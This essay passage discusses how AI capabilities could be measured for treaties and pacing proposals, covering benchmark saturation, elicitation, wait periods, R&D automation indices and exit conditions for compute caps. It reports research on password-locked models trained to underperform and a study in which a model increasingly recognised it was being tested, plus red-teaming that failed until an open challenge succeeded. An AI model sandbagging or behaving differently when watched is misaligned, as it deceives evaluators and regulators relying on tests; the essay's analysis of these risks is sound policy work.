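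Tests also become less useful as models near the maximum score. On a harness where Astra scores 99.9 percent, ARC-AGI-3 can't show how much stronger the next model is. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise lawmakers to plan for replacing a threshold's metric as well as its value, and they note that AI evaluation still lacks a rigorous science. California can change its metric by passing a law, but changing a treaty's metric would need the consent of every party, including any that the old metric favored.

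### Reasons to score low

Elicitation means drawing out a model's full ability in testing. Testers may reword the questions, give the model tools and more time, or train it further on similar tasks. A low score might mean the model is weak or the testers did not try hard enough. MIRI lists poor elicitation among the weaknesses of current tests, along with the difficulty of predicting real-world behavior from test results.

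Developers usually want high scores today because scores help sell models, but under a ceiling they would want low ones. A developer could give the inspectors a poor harness, or train the model to answer certain questions badly unless the request contains a password. Researchers have built models like this and found that a little further training on correct answers often restores the hidden ability. Inspectors could use the same method, but retraining a model requires far more access than asking it questions.

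The model's own behavior may also distort a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, tracked a model through an experimental training run. The share of test cases in which its written reasoning suggested it had recognized a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. The tests measured bad behavior rather than skill, so they don't show that the model hid any abilities. But they make a good result harder to trust, since the model may behave differently when it doesn't think it is being tested.

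An AI treaty could borrow from START I's minimum warhead counts by presuming that a model is at least as capable as others trained with a similar number of operations. Tests could then raise a model's rating, but lowering it would require strong evidence. The EU's AI Act already works much like this for models above its threshold. Inspectors would still have to measure compute, and the presumption would underrate a model whose developer had found much better methods.

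### What the pacing proposals would measure

In 2026 several people inside AI companies called for slower progress, which raises the question of how to measure its pace. The July letter "Pacing the Frontier", signed by 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, proposed no measure. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

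Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called for slowing "the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Amodei's plan included evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second step would limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress", but his outline gives no unit for that rate. The same month, the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The agreement might produce a count of accidents, but it does not limit what AI systems can do.

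Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. The index is aimed directly at recursive self-improvement, the feared process in which AI systems build their successors without people. But Anthropic uses its own models to make the ratings, and a company under a ceiling could lower its score by putting a person nominally in charge of each project.

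Other measures of the same trend give different impressions. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. METR, which Anthropic has let assess its models and practices, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A 50 percent ceiling on automation would rule out the company's coding but permit its research.

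On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. One would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and would let the regulator extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. The Straits Times sees the difference between the two waits as a sign of commercial pressure on AI companies, while Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

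A wait can be measured in days, which is an advantage. Suppose a company needs 100 days to build its next model with the old model's help, and keeps using the old model while it waits.

| Waiting period | Days to build if the new model doubles the pace | Days to build if the new model makes the pace ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 |
| 14 days | 57 | 23 |
| 60 days | 80 | 64 |
| 90 days | 95 | 91 |

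A 14-day wait delays the company by only a week in the first case, but it more than doubles the time in the second. The rule therefore works best against the runaway improvement that Amodei fears, and even a short wait would slow it somewhat.

The rule still depends on a measure of ability, because someone has to decide which models are capable enough to trigger the wait. If the trigger were a gain of ten points on some scale, a company could avoid the wait by building a series of models that each gained nine. A similar problem arose under START I over when a modified missile became a new type. One solution is to compare each model with the last one that had to wait, so that small gains add up.

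The other difficulty is that the limit depends on the purpose of the research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's wait covers research aimed at making future models more capable, while safety and security work can use the new model at once. A tool that finds errors in training code could serve both kinds of work. The Washington treaty's tonnage rule had the same weakness, since it counted stores that a navy "intended" to carry in war. Evaluators with the access that Amodei proposes could at least see which projects used the new model.

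His last principle is closest to a ceiling on abilities. It would let regulators block the training or deployment of a model that passes certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Like the companies' own levels, these thresholds would be conditional, so a highly capable model with matching safeguards would be legal. Neither La Nación nor Mynavi News mentions a test for whether a model has passed a threshold. Parekh reports that Amodei credited OpenAI with a new "perplexity" yardstick for capability. Perplexity normally measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight each time has a perplexity of 8. Testers can calculate perplexity precisely, but they would still have to work out which value corresponds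 to a dangerous ability.

Some critics want an outright ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw "AI too powerful for humans to control". The ban would target the AI that people fear without using a proxy, but a test for such AI would have to show whether people could control a model that nobody has yet built.

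### Deciding when a limit should end

Capability measures can also help decide when to relax a limit on something else. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a cap on training compute like MIRI's and asks what would have to happen before the parties could raise it. None of the eight treaties and conventions Finke reviewed sets out conditions under which the parties would consider its purpose achieved and end it. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave early.

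Finke judges possible conditions partly by whether they track the real risk (accuracy) and whether everyone could agree that the parties had met them (verifiability).

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High |
| A single AI project run jointly by the parties | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety research and in society's readiness | High | Medium |

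The ratings are rough, and the one for incidents seems generous. Finke concedes that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused some harm, and that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. A low number of incidents with today's models would also be weak evidence that much stronger models were safe.

Progress in safety could mean building a model that scores above a set level of ability and still resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Developers would then have a reason to score high, and they might prepare for the test without making the model safe. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none got harmful output in all ten test cases. In an open challenge, several people succeeded within five days. If the parties had relied on the first result, they would have raised the cap too early.

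Nobody can yet write a good condition, so Finke recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organization would propose one. If the parties could not agree on the condition, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. An extension seems to need everyone's consent, so a country that wanted the cap gone could refuse. This is a serious weakness. Making extension automatic unless the parties voted against it would help, but some governments might then refuse to sign. A party could also withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data center took about that long to build.

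Finke thinks a limit on abilities might not need exit conditions, because it would restrict only what was dangerous. But nobody has defined levels of ability precisely enough to stop developers from getting around them.

Anthropic already faces a small version of the exit problem. It has postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The company itself will judge whether it has made enough progress on safety and security by then, and Amodei has said it will wait longer if it has not.
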